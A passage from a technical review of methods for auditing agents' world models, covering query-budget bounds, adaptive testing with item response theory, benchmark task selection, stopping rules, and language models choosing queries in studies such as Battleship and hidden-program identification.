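Few agents are competent at everything, and *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that one weakness is enough to rule out any uniform guarantee, at least for an agent whose actions depend only on the current state and goal. Suppose the agent achieves 95% of the best possible success rate on some goal. On a longer goal that requires it to do the same thing 45 times, returning to the start each time, it achieves less than a tenth of the best possible rate, because 0.95^45 is about 0.099. This doesn't contradict the original theorem,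 which assumes competence only up to a chosen depth. But it means a questioner can't keep improving the estimate by asking about ever deeper goals.

Lu and colleagues therefore require competence only on goals that test one particular transition. Their query offers a choice between exactly *r* successes in *n* attempts and exactly *r* + 1. A perfect agent prefers the lower number when

P ≤ (r + 1)/(n + 1)

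For the door and ten attempts, the robot prefers seven openings to six, because 0.7 is above 7/11. It also prefers seven to eight, because 0.7 is below 8/11. The estimate is the midpoint, 7.5/11 = 0.68. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, and δ is below 0.5, the error is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

Here *n* is the number of attempts, not the depth. With 100 attempts and δ = 0.1, the new bound for the door is 0.032, compared with 0.048 from the original theorem. But the second term doesn't shrink as *n* grows, so with 1,000 attempts the new bound is 0.027, higher than the original 0.015.

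To certify a transition, the algorithm checks whether the true probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply. The assessor must therefore already know that probability or have a good estimate of it from a simulator or records. This means the method can audit where the agent's implicit model is right, but it can't replace a method for learning an unknown environment.

Lu and colleagues tested ten agents, each trained on 4,000 random steps in a world with 20 states and 5 actions. The share of transitions that passed depended strongly on how strict the test was:

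| Failure rate allowed | 25 attempts | 100 attempts | 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26.0% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 46.0% | 29.2% | 24.7% |
| 15% | 53.5% | 40.2% | 35.0% |

Certified transitions had much smaller errors than uncertified ones. The filter largely guarantees this, because it keeps only transitions whose true probability is close to the estimate. At 100 attempts and a 1% failure rate, the new bound exceeded the actual average error by 0.0035, and the original bound by 0.0531. The comparison appears to use the same *n* in both formulas, although *n* means the number of attempts in one and depth in the other. Correcting this would lower the original bound by about 30%, but it would still be much looser than the new one.

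Results from an environment based on Atari games are harder to reconcile with the theory. At the strictest setting, the average error rose from 0.028 with 10 attempts to 0.053 with 100. The theorem's upper bound on the error for a certified transition with 100 attempts is 0.008.

A more practical demonstration used a maze with 625 states. When the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, it often got stuck in loops. The demonstration illustrates how an assessor might use the certificates, but two tasks provide little evidence of how reliable they are.

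The assessor learns less from a transition that fails the test, because the agent may have a wrong model or may have the right one and plan badly. Lu and colleagues show that assuming the agent plans well, and then looking for a world in which its behaviour makes sense, leads to errors. Suppose the best possible agent would achieve a goal of depth 10 with probability 0.8, and the actual agent achieves it with less than half that probability. Any model in which the actual agent's failure rate is only 10% must then be wrong about the results of some action by a total variation distance of more than 0.017.

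## Query budget, accuracy and when to stop

The number of queries an assessor needs depends on how accurate the model has to be. Some assessors want exact identification, meaning a model functionally equivalent to the agent's own. L* and the Agent Interrogation Algorithm both aim for this. Other assessors can accept a model that makes wrong predictions for a small share of queries, such as 5%. An assessor with a fixed query budget looks for the most accurate model it can learn within that budget.

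### Random queries and an approximately correct model

An assessor who can accept a small error may draw queries at random and choose any candidate model that fits all the responses. Suppose the agent is deterministic and truthful, and its true model is one of N candidates. Call a candidate bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of queries. The probability that a given bad candidate fits the responses to n independent queries is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). There are fewer than N bad candidates, so the probability that any of them fits all n responses is less than N × e^(−εn).

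To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to ask

n ≥ ln(N/δ) / ε

random queries. The toy case of two actions and five facts has 7^10 models. For an error of 5% and a confidence of 95%, the formula gives (19.46 + 3.00)/0.05, or about 450 queries.

| Candidate models | Error allowed | Confidence | Random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7^10 (toy case) | 5% | 95% | 450 |
| 7^10 (toy case) | 5% | 99.9% | 528 |
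| 7^10 (toy case) | 1% | 95% | 2,246 |
| 7^108 (Logistics) | 5% | 95% | 4,264 |

Raising the confidence takes few extra queries, but cutting the error from 5% to 1% takes five times as many. The number of queries grows slowly with the number of candidate models. Logistics has about 10^83 times as many models as the toy case but needs less than ten times as many queries. An assessor with a fixed budget can solve the formula for the error instead. In the toy case, 100 random queries guarantee an error of at most 22% with the same confidence.

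The Agent Interrogation Algorithm would typically identify the toy model exactly with about 20 queries, one per slot. Random queries have the advantage that the assessor can send them all at once and doesn't need a planner to construct them.

The guarantee covers only queries like the random ones. Suppose an action works only when each of the five facts has a particular value, which is true in 1 of the 32 conceivable starting states. A model that gets one of these values backwards is wrong in two states, the one where the action works and the one where the model predicts it does. If half of the queries try this action and half try the other one, the model is wrong on about 3% of them. This is within the 5% limit, even though the model is wrong about the only state in which the agent can perform the action.

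### When an adaptive policy needs fewer queries

An adaptive policy can always do at least as well as a fixed list of queries, because it can ignore the responses and follow the list. How much better it can do depends on the agents. *Adaptivity Under Realizability Constraints* (Kratsios, Neuman and Petersen, 2026) constructs a family of agents for which the difference is very large.

Each agent in the family hides a path of nested squares on a square map. The path leads into one quarter of the map, then into one quarter of that quarter, and so on for ten levels. A query is a point on the map, and the response is a number. Each square on the path adds 1 to the response if the query is near the square's middle, less if it is towards the edge, and nothing if it is outside.

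An adaptive questioner first asks about the centres of the four quarters. Only the quarter on the path gives a response above zero, so the questioner divides that quarter into four and asks again, subtracting the contributions of the squares already found. After ten levels of four queries each, 40 in total, the questioner knows the agent exactly.

A fixed list needs far more queries. After nine divisions the map has 4^9 = 262,144 small squares, so a list with fewer points leaves at least one square without a query. Two agents whose paths enter that square but end in different quarters of it give the same responses to the whole list. Any prediction the questioner makes will therefore be off by 1/2 or more somewhere on the map for at least one of the two agents. In d dimensions with L levels, adaptive questioning takes 2^d × L queries, while a fixed list takes 2^(d(L−1)).

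Adaptivity helps here because each response shows where to ask next. With Moore's combination lock, a failed code doesn't indicate which code to try next, so the tester can do just as well by writing the list of codes in advance and stopping when the lock opens. Adaptivity also doesn't help if an agent can report each entry of its own model. In the toy case, the questioner needs all 20 answers and can ask the questions in any order.

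Kratsios and colleagues also show that the gain from adaptive questioning depends on how much the questioner can compute. In one of their examples, an agent has several settings and a number that is a known but complicated function of them. A questioner with unlimited computing power can use a fixed list of queries to get the settings and then calculate the number, so an adaptive policy with the same number of queries has no advantage. If the questioner has to use a small neural network that can't calculate the function, an adaptive policy does better, because one of the settings gives the place where the agent displays the number and the questioner can look there.

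Another example has the opposite result. The complicated function determines where the agent displays a hidden yes or no. A questioner with unlimited computing power can work out where to look, but one with a small network can't, and does no better than with a fixed list of questions. A similar problem arises in Logistics, where a program would need months to score every ten-step query and choose one.

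### An agent described by one number

Sometimes a user only wants to know how capable an agent is. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes a test-taker by one number, the ability θ. Each test question, or item, has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the item separates weak test-takers from strong ones. The probability that the agent passes the item is

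p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The ability is a very coarse model of the agent, but it predicts the agent's chance of passing every item in the collection. An agent whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes that item half the time.

The amount that an item reveals about the ability, called its Fisher information, is a² × p(1 − p). It is highest when p is one half, so items that are far too easy or far too hard say little. The standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A standard error of 0.3 therefore takes a total of 1/0.3² = 11.1. With a discrimination of 1, this means:

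| Agent's chance of passing each item | Information per item | Items for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 45 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 124 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1,123 |

Doubling the discrimination quadruples the information from each item, so 12 well-matched items would then be enough to reach a standard error of 0.3. That is still fairly imprecise, because the 95% margin is about 0.59 in either direction. An agent that seems to pass an item half of the time might really pass it anywhere from 36% to 64% of the time. At the original discrimination, halving the standard error to 0.15 takes 178 well-matched items.

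The tester doesn't know in advance which items match the agent, so the test has to adapt. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive test that uses medical questions. It starts with a random item and estimates the model's ability from the response. It then repeatedly picks the unused item that is most informative at the current estimate and updates the estimate. In one version, the test stops when the standard error of the estimate falls below a threshold. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) uses the same stopping rule and extends the method to items with graded scores.

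### Adaptive tests of language models

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used published results from 102 language models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of the items in six benchmarks. They tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 checkpoints during its training. Their Fluid Benchmarking method chooses items by Fisher information and stops after a fixed number of items.

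The table uses two kinds of error to compare Fluid Benchmarking with competing methods that used the same number of items. Rank distance is how far a model's predicted rank is from its true rank on a different benchmark of the same ability. Variation is how much the score jumps up and down between neighbouring points in training, relative to its overall change.

| Items per benchmark | Rank distance, competitor | Rank distance, Fluid | Variation, competitor | Variation, Fluid |
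|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 |
| 143 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 5.5 |

On MMLU, a large test of knowledge and reasoning, Fluid Benchmarking did better on both measures than random selection with fifty times as many items. But Hofmann and colleagues found that it predicted ranks better because it scored models by ability instead of by the share of correct answers. Choosing the items adaptively mainly made the scores steadier. With 143 items, Fluid Benchmarking predicted ranks hardly better than its competitor, but its scores varied less than a third as much.

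*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports similar savings from a later method by Li and colleagues, which also uses Fisher information and cuts the number of items by up to 90%. The same paper notes that these methods usually need items whose difficulty is already known, which a new benchmark does not have.

Adaptive tests also suit some purposes better than others. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies Fluid Benchmarking to safety tests. An adaptive test skips items that a generally safe model would almost certainly pass, which is efficient if a single score describes the model well. But the test may miss a dangerous weakness on one otherwise easy item. A tester who wants to find such weaknesses has to cover the whole range of items.

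In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) review 119 papers on more efficient testing and note that the gains depend on how close the models are. For example, if two models pass 50% and 70% of random items, about 45 items each are enough for the difference to exceed its 95% margin of error. If they pass 70% and 72%, it takes about 4,000 items each, more than many benchmarks contain. Adaptive tests also take longer, because each choice of item has to wait for the previous response. They give different models different items, which makes the results harder to compare and reproduce.

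### Choosing test tasks for AI agents

Tests cost more for agents that carry out long tasks, such as fixing software bugs. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which tasks to run, using published results on ten benchmarks with 12 to 101 agents each. All the methods choose the tasks before the agent starts, so none is adaptive. The table shows the median results of four methods when the tester runs 100 of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

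| How the tester chooses 100 tasks | Error in success rate (percentage points) | Failures found | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 | 27.4 | $45 |
| From many categories in turn | 1.8 | 29.0 | $47 |
| Tasks that about half of other agents solve | 12.6 | 39.8 | $63 |
| Tasks that a language model rates as hardest | 25.8 | 53.0 | $80 |

Running all 500 tasks costs about $225. Choosing tasks by categories such as software project and description length roughly halved the error of random selection on this benchmark. This method had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks, but its error on a set of programming contest problems was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. On average, random selection doesn't produce such unexpectedly large errors. For an agent that solves 73% of the tasks, sampling theory predicts an average error of 3.2 points from 100 random tasks,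 close to what Asgari and colleagues found.

The poor result for tasks of medium difficulty seems to contradict item response theory, according to which they are the most informative. This is probably because the experiment used the plain success rate as the score. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are easy and half are medium, and an agent solves 95% of the easy ones and 73% of the medium ones. Its true success rate is 84%, but a tester who runs only the medium tasks and uses the plain success rate gets 73%. With item response theory, the tester could use the same responses to estimate the agent's ability and predict its success on the easy tasks. The experiment therefore shows that informative tasks need a suitable scoring method.

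Choosing tasks by a language model's difficulty ratings nearly doubled the number of failures found in 100 tasks. But hard tasks cost more to run, which removes most of the benefit for a tester whose budget is in dollars. By the figures in the table, each failure cost about $1.51 with the ratings and $1.64 with random selection. The first figure excludes the one-time cost of rating all the tasks, about $8 in total. On a multilingual version of the benchmark, random selection was cheaper, at about $1.95 per failure compared with $2.35 with the ratings.

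### Four rules for stopping

A questioner can stop when one candidate model is left, when one candidate is probable enough, when further queries are not worth the effort, or when the query budget runs out. Each rule gives a different guarantee, and most of them depend on the true model being among the candidates.

| Stop when | Guarantee if the true model is a candidate | What can go wrong if it isn't |
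|---|---|---|
| all candidates left are functionally equivalent | exact identification, if responses are truthful | a wrong model may be the only survivor |
| one candidate has a probability of at least 1 − δ | at most a δ chance of error, if the prior and the predicted response probabilities are right | probability collects on the least bad candidate |
| the next query is worth less than it costs | no single further query is worth buying | wrong candidates that agree make every query look worthless |
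| the budget is spent | a limit on cost | the error is unknown without separate tests |

#### One candidate left

If no candidate fits the responses, the questioner learns that the true model is missing, but often a wrong candidate still fits. Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World*, measured how often this happens when a program tries to recognise which version of the TLS protocol a device runs. They had 596 implementations that behaved in 22 different ways. The program had models of these behaviours and used a fingerprint, a set of input sequences that together distinguish all the known models.

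With one model removed at random, the program still matched every implementation to some model, so it misidentified those whose model was missing, on average 4.5% of all implementations. With half of the models missing, 45.9% of its matches were wrong, and it reported no match for only 2.2% of implementations.

The fingerprint contains only the queries needed to separate known models. Suppose two known versions respond differently to a second greeting. A third version might respond as one of them does, but behave differently if the two sides exchange keys before the second greeting. A fingerprint of two greetings can't reveal this difference.

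#### One candidate probable enough

Chan and Cotterell's program stops when a candidate has more than half of the total probability, so the candidate is only more likely to be right than wrong. A threshold of 99% is safer, and if the probabilities are correct, the questioner can check after every response whether a candidate has reached it without raising the risk of error. Repeated checks do raise that risk with ordinary significance tests. If a questioner tests a correct model at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of responses, the chance of rejecting it at some point is about 19%. Some of the methods that Ling and colleagues review use tests that stay valid however often the questioner checks the results.

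A high probability can still be misleading, because the probabilities of the candidates add up to 1 even when every candidate is wrong. Suppose a questioner considers two success rates for a robot that picks up cans, 0.7 and 0.5, and the true rate is 0.95. Each attempt favours 0.7 by 0.42 bits on average, so after about 16 attempts the questioner is 99% sure of the wrong rate.

The questioner can notice the error by checking whether the winning candidate fits the data. A robot with a success rate of 0.7 would have only a 2.6% chance of succeeding at least 15 times in 16 attempts.

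The standard error in an adaptive test has a similar weakness. The tester calculates it from the properties of the items and the estimated ability, without checking whether one number describes the agent well. If an agent solves hard legal problems and fails easy arithmetic, the standard error still falls as the test goes on.

#### Gain below cost

The questioner has to express gain and cost in the same units to compare them. Suppose a query costs $0.45, the average for a task on SWE-bench Verified, and a wrong conclusion would cost the user $1,000. The questioner can stop once the probability of error is below 0.045%, because even a query that removed all doubt would cost more than it saved on average.

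Above that level, a questioner who looks only one query ahead can stop too early. For the robot whose ten lamps display a fault's number, eleven queries together identify the fault, but no single query reveals much about it. A questioner who weighs each query separately would therefore give up before asking anything, even though the true model is among the candidates.

#### Budget spent

Fluid Benchmarking stops after a fixed number of queries, which makes the length of the test predictable. The questioner can also reserve part of the budget for testing the final model on random queries that were not used to choose it. If the model predicts all of 59 random responses correctly, the questioner can be 95% confident that it is wrong on less than 5% of such queries. This holds whether or not the true model was among the candidates, so the check is also useful with the other stopping rules.

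### Updating the model of a changed agent

An assessor who already has a model of the agent can save queries after an update. Nayyar and colleagues wrote a program for this, DAAISy, and give the example of a rover that could collect rock samples with a half-charged battery but needs a full one after an update. Mission planners who don't know about the change would send it out without a full charge and find that it can't collect samples.

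DAAISy starts with the old model and a short record of the agent's new behaviour, and looks for slots that may have changed:

1. If the agent does something that the old model rules out, the program marks the slots responsible. This finds new abilities.
2. Lost abilities are harder to find, because a record of successful actions doesn't show what the agent can no longer do. The program therefore has the agent reach its goals in as few steps as possible, and compares its plans with the shortest ones under the old model. If the old model allows a shorter plan, some action has become harder or impossible. The program marks all slots of the first action on which the two plans differ.
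3. It clears the marked slots and fills them in again by questioning the agent. If the record contains a state in which the action worked, the program changes one fact in that state and has the agent try again.

The old model might allow the rover to take a sample at once, when the rover actually recharges first. The program would then ask about the conditions for taking a sample and could leave the rover's driving rules alone.

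Nayyar and colleagues tested DAAISy in six planning domains, with a record of only ten actions for each. The table shows the average number of queries when half of the slots had changed. The figures for starting afresh are the numbers of queries the Agent Interrogation Algorithm took to reach the same accuracy.

| Domain | Slots | Updating with DAAISy | Starting afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 6.5 | 15 |
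| Miconic | 36 | 7.7 | 32 |
| Satellite | 50 | 9 | 34 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 11.4 | 40 |
| Termes | 134 | 27 | 115 |
| Rovers | 402 | 61 | 316 |

The Agent Interrogation Algorithm needed 2.3 to 5.2 times as many queries as DAAISy, but it can continue until it has the exact model. DAAISy stops when it has filled the marked slots, so a changed slot keeps its old value if nothing in the record conflicts with that value. DAAISy's models were nearly exact in Gripper and Blocksworld when up to 40% of the slots had changed. With more than half changed, they were at least 70% accurate in five of the six domains, whereas the old model would have been less than 50% accurate.

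The method works best after small updates, but the assessor doesn't know in advance how large an update was. Nayyar and colleagues don't say how large a change would make it better to start afresh. They also changed slots at random, while a real update may change several related rules together. The method also requires the shortest plans, but many agents reach their goals by roundabout routes even when nothing is wrong with them.

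### Recognising an agent that behaves like a known one

An old model can also help with a different agent. Many devices use the same few Bluetooth chips or encryption programs, so an assessor who examines hundreds of devices will meet the same behaviour repeatedly. Learning a model of each device from the beginning wastes queries, while matching devices only to known models leads to the errors that Kruger and colleagues measured. Their program INFERNAL combines the two approaches:

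1. It uses a fingerprint to find the known model that best matches the device.
2. It tests that model on further input sequences, as a learner does in place of an equivalence query.
3. If no model matches or the test finds a mismatch, it learns a new model and adds it to the collection. It uses a version of L# that looks for states familiar from the known models.

With 11 of the 22 TLS models known at the start, INFERNAL used fewer interactions and was more accurate than learning every device from scratch with L#. The table counts each input and each reset as one interaction.

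| Method | Interactions for 596 implementations | Average per implementation | Wrong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| L# for every implementation | 14.2 million | about 23,800 | 32.9% |
| INFERNAL | 3.5 million | about 5,900 | 0.7% |

With 21 of the 22 models known, INFERNAL made no mistakes. L# did badly because the test of its guesses often missed rare behaviour. With a lighter test that took only 2.6 million interactions, 75.9% of its models were wrong. An earlier model can therefore improve accuracy as well as reduce the number of queries, because it contains differences that took a lot of effort to find and that the learner can now check for directly.

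Kruger and colleagues also calculate how many equivalence queries INFERNAL can save if a perfect teacher is available. Let i be the number of devices, m the number of different models and n the largest number of states. Learning each device from scratch takes at most i × n equivalence queries, while INFERNAL's approach takes at most m × n + i. For 596 devices, 22 models and 14 states, the limits are 8,344 and 904. The saving disappears if every device behaves differently, because INFERNAL then has to learn a separate model for each one.

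Without a perfect teacher, the assessor has to decide how thoroughly to test each match. In the experiments, a systematic test that allows for two extra states almost eliminated wrong models, but took significantly more interactions than random tests. The researchers could count the wrong models because they knew the true ones. When the true model is unknown, they suggest learning the same device several times with different random tests and doubling the number of tests until all runs produce the same model. Agreement between runs is useful evidence, but every run may miss behaviour that appears only after a rare sequence of inputs, such as the code of Moore's lock.

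## Language models as questioners

L# and the Agent Interrogation Algorithm can only find rules in a form that their designers fixed in advance. A language model can guess rules that nobody listed beforehand. Some researchers let the language model read the responses so far and choose the next query itself. Others have it propose queries and candidate models of the agent, while a separate program scores the queries by expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that each would bring.

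Suppose a hidden program turns the list 3, 1, 2 into the number 3. The language model proposes that the program might return the largest number, the first number or the length of the list. The list 4, 2, 1, 0 is a useless query, because all three candidates predict 4. The list 5, 9 separates them, because they predict 9, 5 and 2. A language model that chooses queries without a scoring program has to identify this difference itself. A scoring program runs the candidates on both lists and calculates an information gain of 0 bits for the first list and 1.58 bits for the second. But if the hidden program adds the last two numbers, the response to 5, 9 is 14, and the language model has to generate a new rule whichever method it uses.

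### Queries chosen by the language model's own judgment

*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) compared learning from random examples with learning from chosen queries on three kinds of hidden system.

| Hidden system | Query | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Program | a list of whole numbers | one whole number |
| Formal language | a string of symbols, such as AABB | whether the rule allows the string |
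| Equation from economics | two baskets of goods | which basket has the higher utility |

The utility of a basket is (Σ aᵢxᵢʳ)^(1/r), where xᵢ is the quantity of good i. The questioner has to find the weights aᵢ and the exponent r.

Most of the experiments used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. In one condition, it received 2 to 100 random examples. In the other, it started with ten random examples and then had 5 to 50 rounds of queries. For programs and formal languages, another version of GPT-4o graded its description of the rule. For equations, the score depended on the error in the estimated numbers.

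GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten random examples. A Bayesian program, which updates the probabilities of explicit candidates, kept improving with more examples on all three tasks. GPT-4o did better on all three tasks when it chose its own queries, but still did worse than the Bayesian program.

The chosen queries might have helped because they were more informative, or because GPT-4o learned something from choosing them. To find out which, Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o's queries and the responses to them to other learners.

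| Learner that received GPT-4o's queries | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o itself, seeing them only as finished data | worse than when it did the questioning |
| Bayesian program | no general advantage over random examples |
| Llama-3.3-70B | equal to or slightly better than random examples, but worse than with its own queries |

The queries were therefore useful mainly to the language model that asked them, possibly because a query usually tests the questioner's current guess. Someone who suspects that only the first number in a list matters will learn a lot from changing the second, while someone with a different guess may learn nothing. However, GPT-4o also wrote down its analysis while questioning, and the handover removed both that analysis and the choice of queries. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

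Other results suggest the analysis mattered. When GPT-4o could analyse the data freely after every five queries, its score rose from 43.4 to 50.8 on programs and from 24.1 to 34.7 on formal languages. When it had to write its guess as Python code instead, its score on programs fell to 19.2.

Geng and colleagues also examined 20 failures on each task from the condition with random examples. On programs, 17 were far too complicated rules, while 16 of those on equations came from neglecting the data. All the hidden systems gave error-free responses, so the results don't show how GPT-4o would perform with noisy ones.

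### Queries that language models waste

Yin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 96 hidden systems in their ORACLE benchmark. The systems included circuits, algorithms, mechanical systems, ciphers, puzzles and opponents in games. Each model had either 10 queries and one attempt at each test question, or 20 queries and two attempts. OpenAI's o3 did best on five of the six kinds of system with 10 queries. It scored above 70% on most easy systems and about 40% on most hard ones.

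The larger budget raised average accuracy by more than 10% on algorithms, circuits and puzzles, but hardly at all on the other three kinds. The second attempt at each test question may account for some of the gains.

In another experiment, three language models questioned circuits and ciphers. In one condition they saw each response immediately, and in the other they saw all the responses after the last query. Their accuracy was nearly the same either way, so Yin and colleagues conclude that the models did not use the responses to improve their later queries.

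In one recorded run, o4-mini had to identify an eight-input circuit based on exclusive-or, an operation whose result is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. It saw every response immediately, but nine of its ten queries had at most one input switched on. Those nine could not distinguish exclusive-or from an ordinary "or", because the two operations differ only when both inputs are on. o4-mini tested that case for only one pair of inputs.

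In the other run, gemini-2.5-pro queried a zigzag cipher, which rearranges the letters of a message. Four of its ten queries were the single letters a, b, c and z, each too short to rearrange. The rest were short words. A long message without repeated letters would have shown where each letter moves in a message of that length. Both language models scored zero on the test questions.

The comparison of immediate and delayed responses is weaker evidence than these runs. A fixed list of queries can work as well as an adaptive policy on some agents, so equal accuracy doesn't always mean the questioner missed a chance to do better by adapting. Yin and colleagues chose circuits and ciphers because they expected adaptation to matter there, but they tested only three language models, all from 2025.

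### Newer language models and early commitment

Newer language models can use queries efficiently. Wu, Zhang and Zhang built BBQ-Bench, a set of 20 hidden functions of numbers or strings, and tested 10 language models and 12 first-year students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 92.5% of the tasks, more than the students. It identified the function 3a − 10b + 5c after three queries, one for each coefficient, and a cubic polynomial after four. For a function that tests whether a number is above 58, it found the threshold by repeatedly halving the search range.

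The less successful language models often settled on a wrong family of rules too early. In one task, the function moves the lowest letter of a string forward by one place in the alphabet, the second-lowest by two, and so on. GPT-4.1 kept asking about strings whose letters were already in alphabetical order and concluded that a letter's position in the string determined how far it moved.

| String | Moves depend on alphabetical rank (correct) | Moves depend on position in the string |
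|---|---|---|
| ab | bd | bd |
| ba | db | cc |

Queries like "ab" fit both rules, however many are asked, while "ba" distinguishes between them. GPT-4.1 eventually tried a string out of alphabetical order but did not detect that the response contradicted its rule.

More data seemed to make GPT-4.1 worse at this task. Given only the initial examples, it guessed the function correctly in 13 of 200 attempts. In ten runs with queries, it was right in 4 of 182 rounds. Wu and colleagues suspected that its notes were carrying earlier mistakes into later rounds, so they repeated the test without notes. It was then right in only 1 of 219 rounds, before it had made any queries. They conclude that the extra data distracted it with patterns that did not generalise. The result comes from one language model on one task, so it may not hold elsewhere.

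BBQ-Bench also gives language models some credit for what they learn from clues outside their queries. After each round, the model had to predict the function's output on test inputs. GPT-5.1 had been considering repeated letters, but switched to the correct rule after it saw that many test inputs contained "ab". A test that asked for the rule itself would avoid this problem. BBQ-Bench also ran only two trials per task for several models, including GPT-5.1.

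*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested how well Gemini 3.1 Pro chose experiments to identify a kinetic mechanism, the series of steps by which a reaction proceeds. The model identified the mechanism more often than a method that spreads its experiments evenly over the available range, or Bayesian optimisation, a standard adaptive method. A program that simulated the possible experiments and chose among them by information gain did better than the model. But the program could also refit the candidate mechanisms while choosing, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing by information gain from that of the extra tools.

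### Scoring questions in Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) adds such a calculation to language models that play a cooperative version of Battleship. A captain has to hit ships hidden on an eight-by-eight grid. On each turn the captain either shoots or asks a yes/no question, and a partner who can see the whole board answers.

The scoring works as follows:

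1. A program samples many arrangements of ships that fit the shots and answers so far.
2. The language model proposes several questions, such as whether any ship touches the top row, and each question becomes a short piece of Python code.
3. The program runs the code on the sampled boards to find the probability p that the true answer is yes.
4. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

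The calculation allows for mistakes by the partner. If the partner gives the wrong answer with probability ε, the gain is

h(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − h(ε)

where h(x) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability x. A question that divides the boards evenly gains 1 bit from a perfect partner, but only 0.53 bits from one who is wrong 10% of the time.

The information gained from a question therefore depends heavily on the partner's accuracy. In a separate test, people answered 92.5% of such questions correctly, while the language model Llama-4-Scout answered 62.2% correctly. If errors are equally likely for both answers, a question that splits the possibilities evenly gains 0.62 bits at human accuracy and only 0.04 bits at Llama-4-Scout's. Having language models reason and write code to find the answer raised their accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on average.

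The program also decides when to stop asking. It compares the best shot's chance of a hit now with the expected chance for the best shot after one more question, multiplied by a discount factor for the delay. Suppose the best shot now has a 40% chance of a hit, and a question should raise this to 55%. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later shot is worth 0.9 × 55% = 49.5%, so the captain asks. With a factor of 0.7, it is worth 38.5%, so the captain shoots.

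Without this help, 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's had an information gain of zero. Scoring almost eliminated such questions and raised the average gain by up to 0.227 bits, to 94.2% of the maximum possible given the partner's error rate. With all the calculations combined, Llama-4-Scout's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against people and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. These increases also reflect better shots and timing, so they overstate the effect of better questions.

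### Scoring queries to a hidden program

The benefit was much smaller when Chan and Cotterell used information gain to identify hidden Python programs. They tested their method on 1,114 functions from the CodeARC benchmark, with a limit of 30 input-output examples. The language model proposes 64 candidate programs, and the method chooses queries from 64 sampled inputs. The table gives results for runs that started with one example.

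| Language model | Accuracy, own judgment | Accuracy, no queries | Accuracy, random queries | Accuracy, information gain | Examples, random queries | Examples, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.4% | 14.6% | 15.8% | 16.7% | 16.2 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21.2% | 13.8 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.9% | 16.8% | 21.3% | 23.0% | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.0% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 33.5% | 11.6 | 10.8 |
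| Olmo 3 7B | 6.3% | 15.9% | 24.3% | 24.1% | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 23.9% | 13.6% | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.7 | 13.5 |

In the "no queries" column, the method asks no questions and returns a program from the group of candidates with the highest probability. This was more accurate than letting the language model choose questions by its own judgment in four of the six cases. The full method beat the language model's own judgment in every case except Ministral 8B. It needs more computation, with 32 to 78 calls to the language model per problem instead of 5 to 10.

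But most of the improvement doesn't come from choosing queries by information gain. Queries chosen this way carried about twice as much guaranteed information as random ones, yet saved only about one example per run and made little difference to accuracy. Chan and Cotterell trace this to the candidate programs. A better query can show that the right program is missing from the candidates, but it can't add it. In 13% to 49% of runs, depending on the language model, no proposed program fitted all the responses. In another 34% to 63%, the method settled on a wrong program.

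If the right program is among the candidates, almost any method of choosing queries finds it quickly. Runs that returned a program used 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average, including the one given at the start. The larger averages in the table seem to come mainly from runs without a fitting program, which are counted as using the whole budget. Saving one example is therefore a considerable improvement for a successful run, but leaves little room for further savings.

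The language models were also overconfident. The group of programs they favoured was right far less often than its probability suggested. Since the method stops once a probability exceeds one half, a strong preference for a wrong program can make it stop before asking any questions. Proposing more candidates helps, and accuracy was still rising at 256.

This difference in candidates probably explains why scoring helped so much more in Battleship. The game's rules determine which boards are possible, so a program can sample from all of them. No comparable set exists for Python programs, so the language model has to generate the right one.

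Scoring could also improve the language model. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a language model both for asking questions with high expected information gain and for the outcomes of its experiments. The same model supplies the hypotheses and probabilities used to estimate this gain. If it is overconfident in the way Chan and Cotterell observed, the training could reward the wrong questions.

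### Counterexamples as feedback

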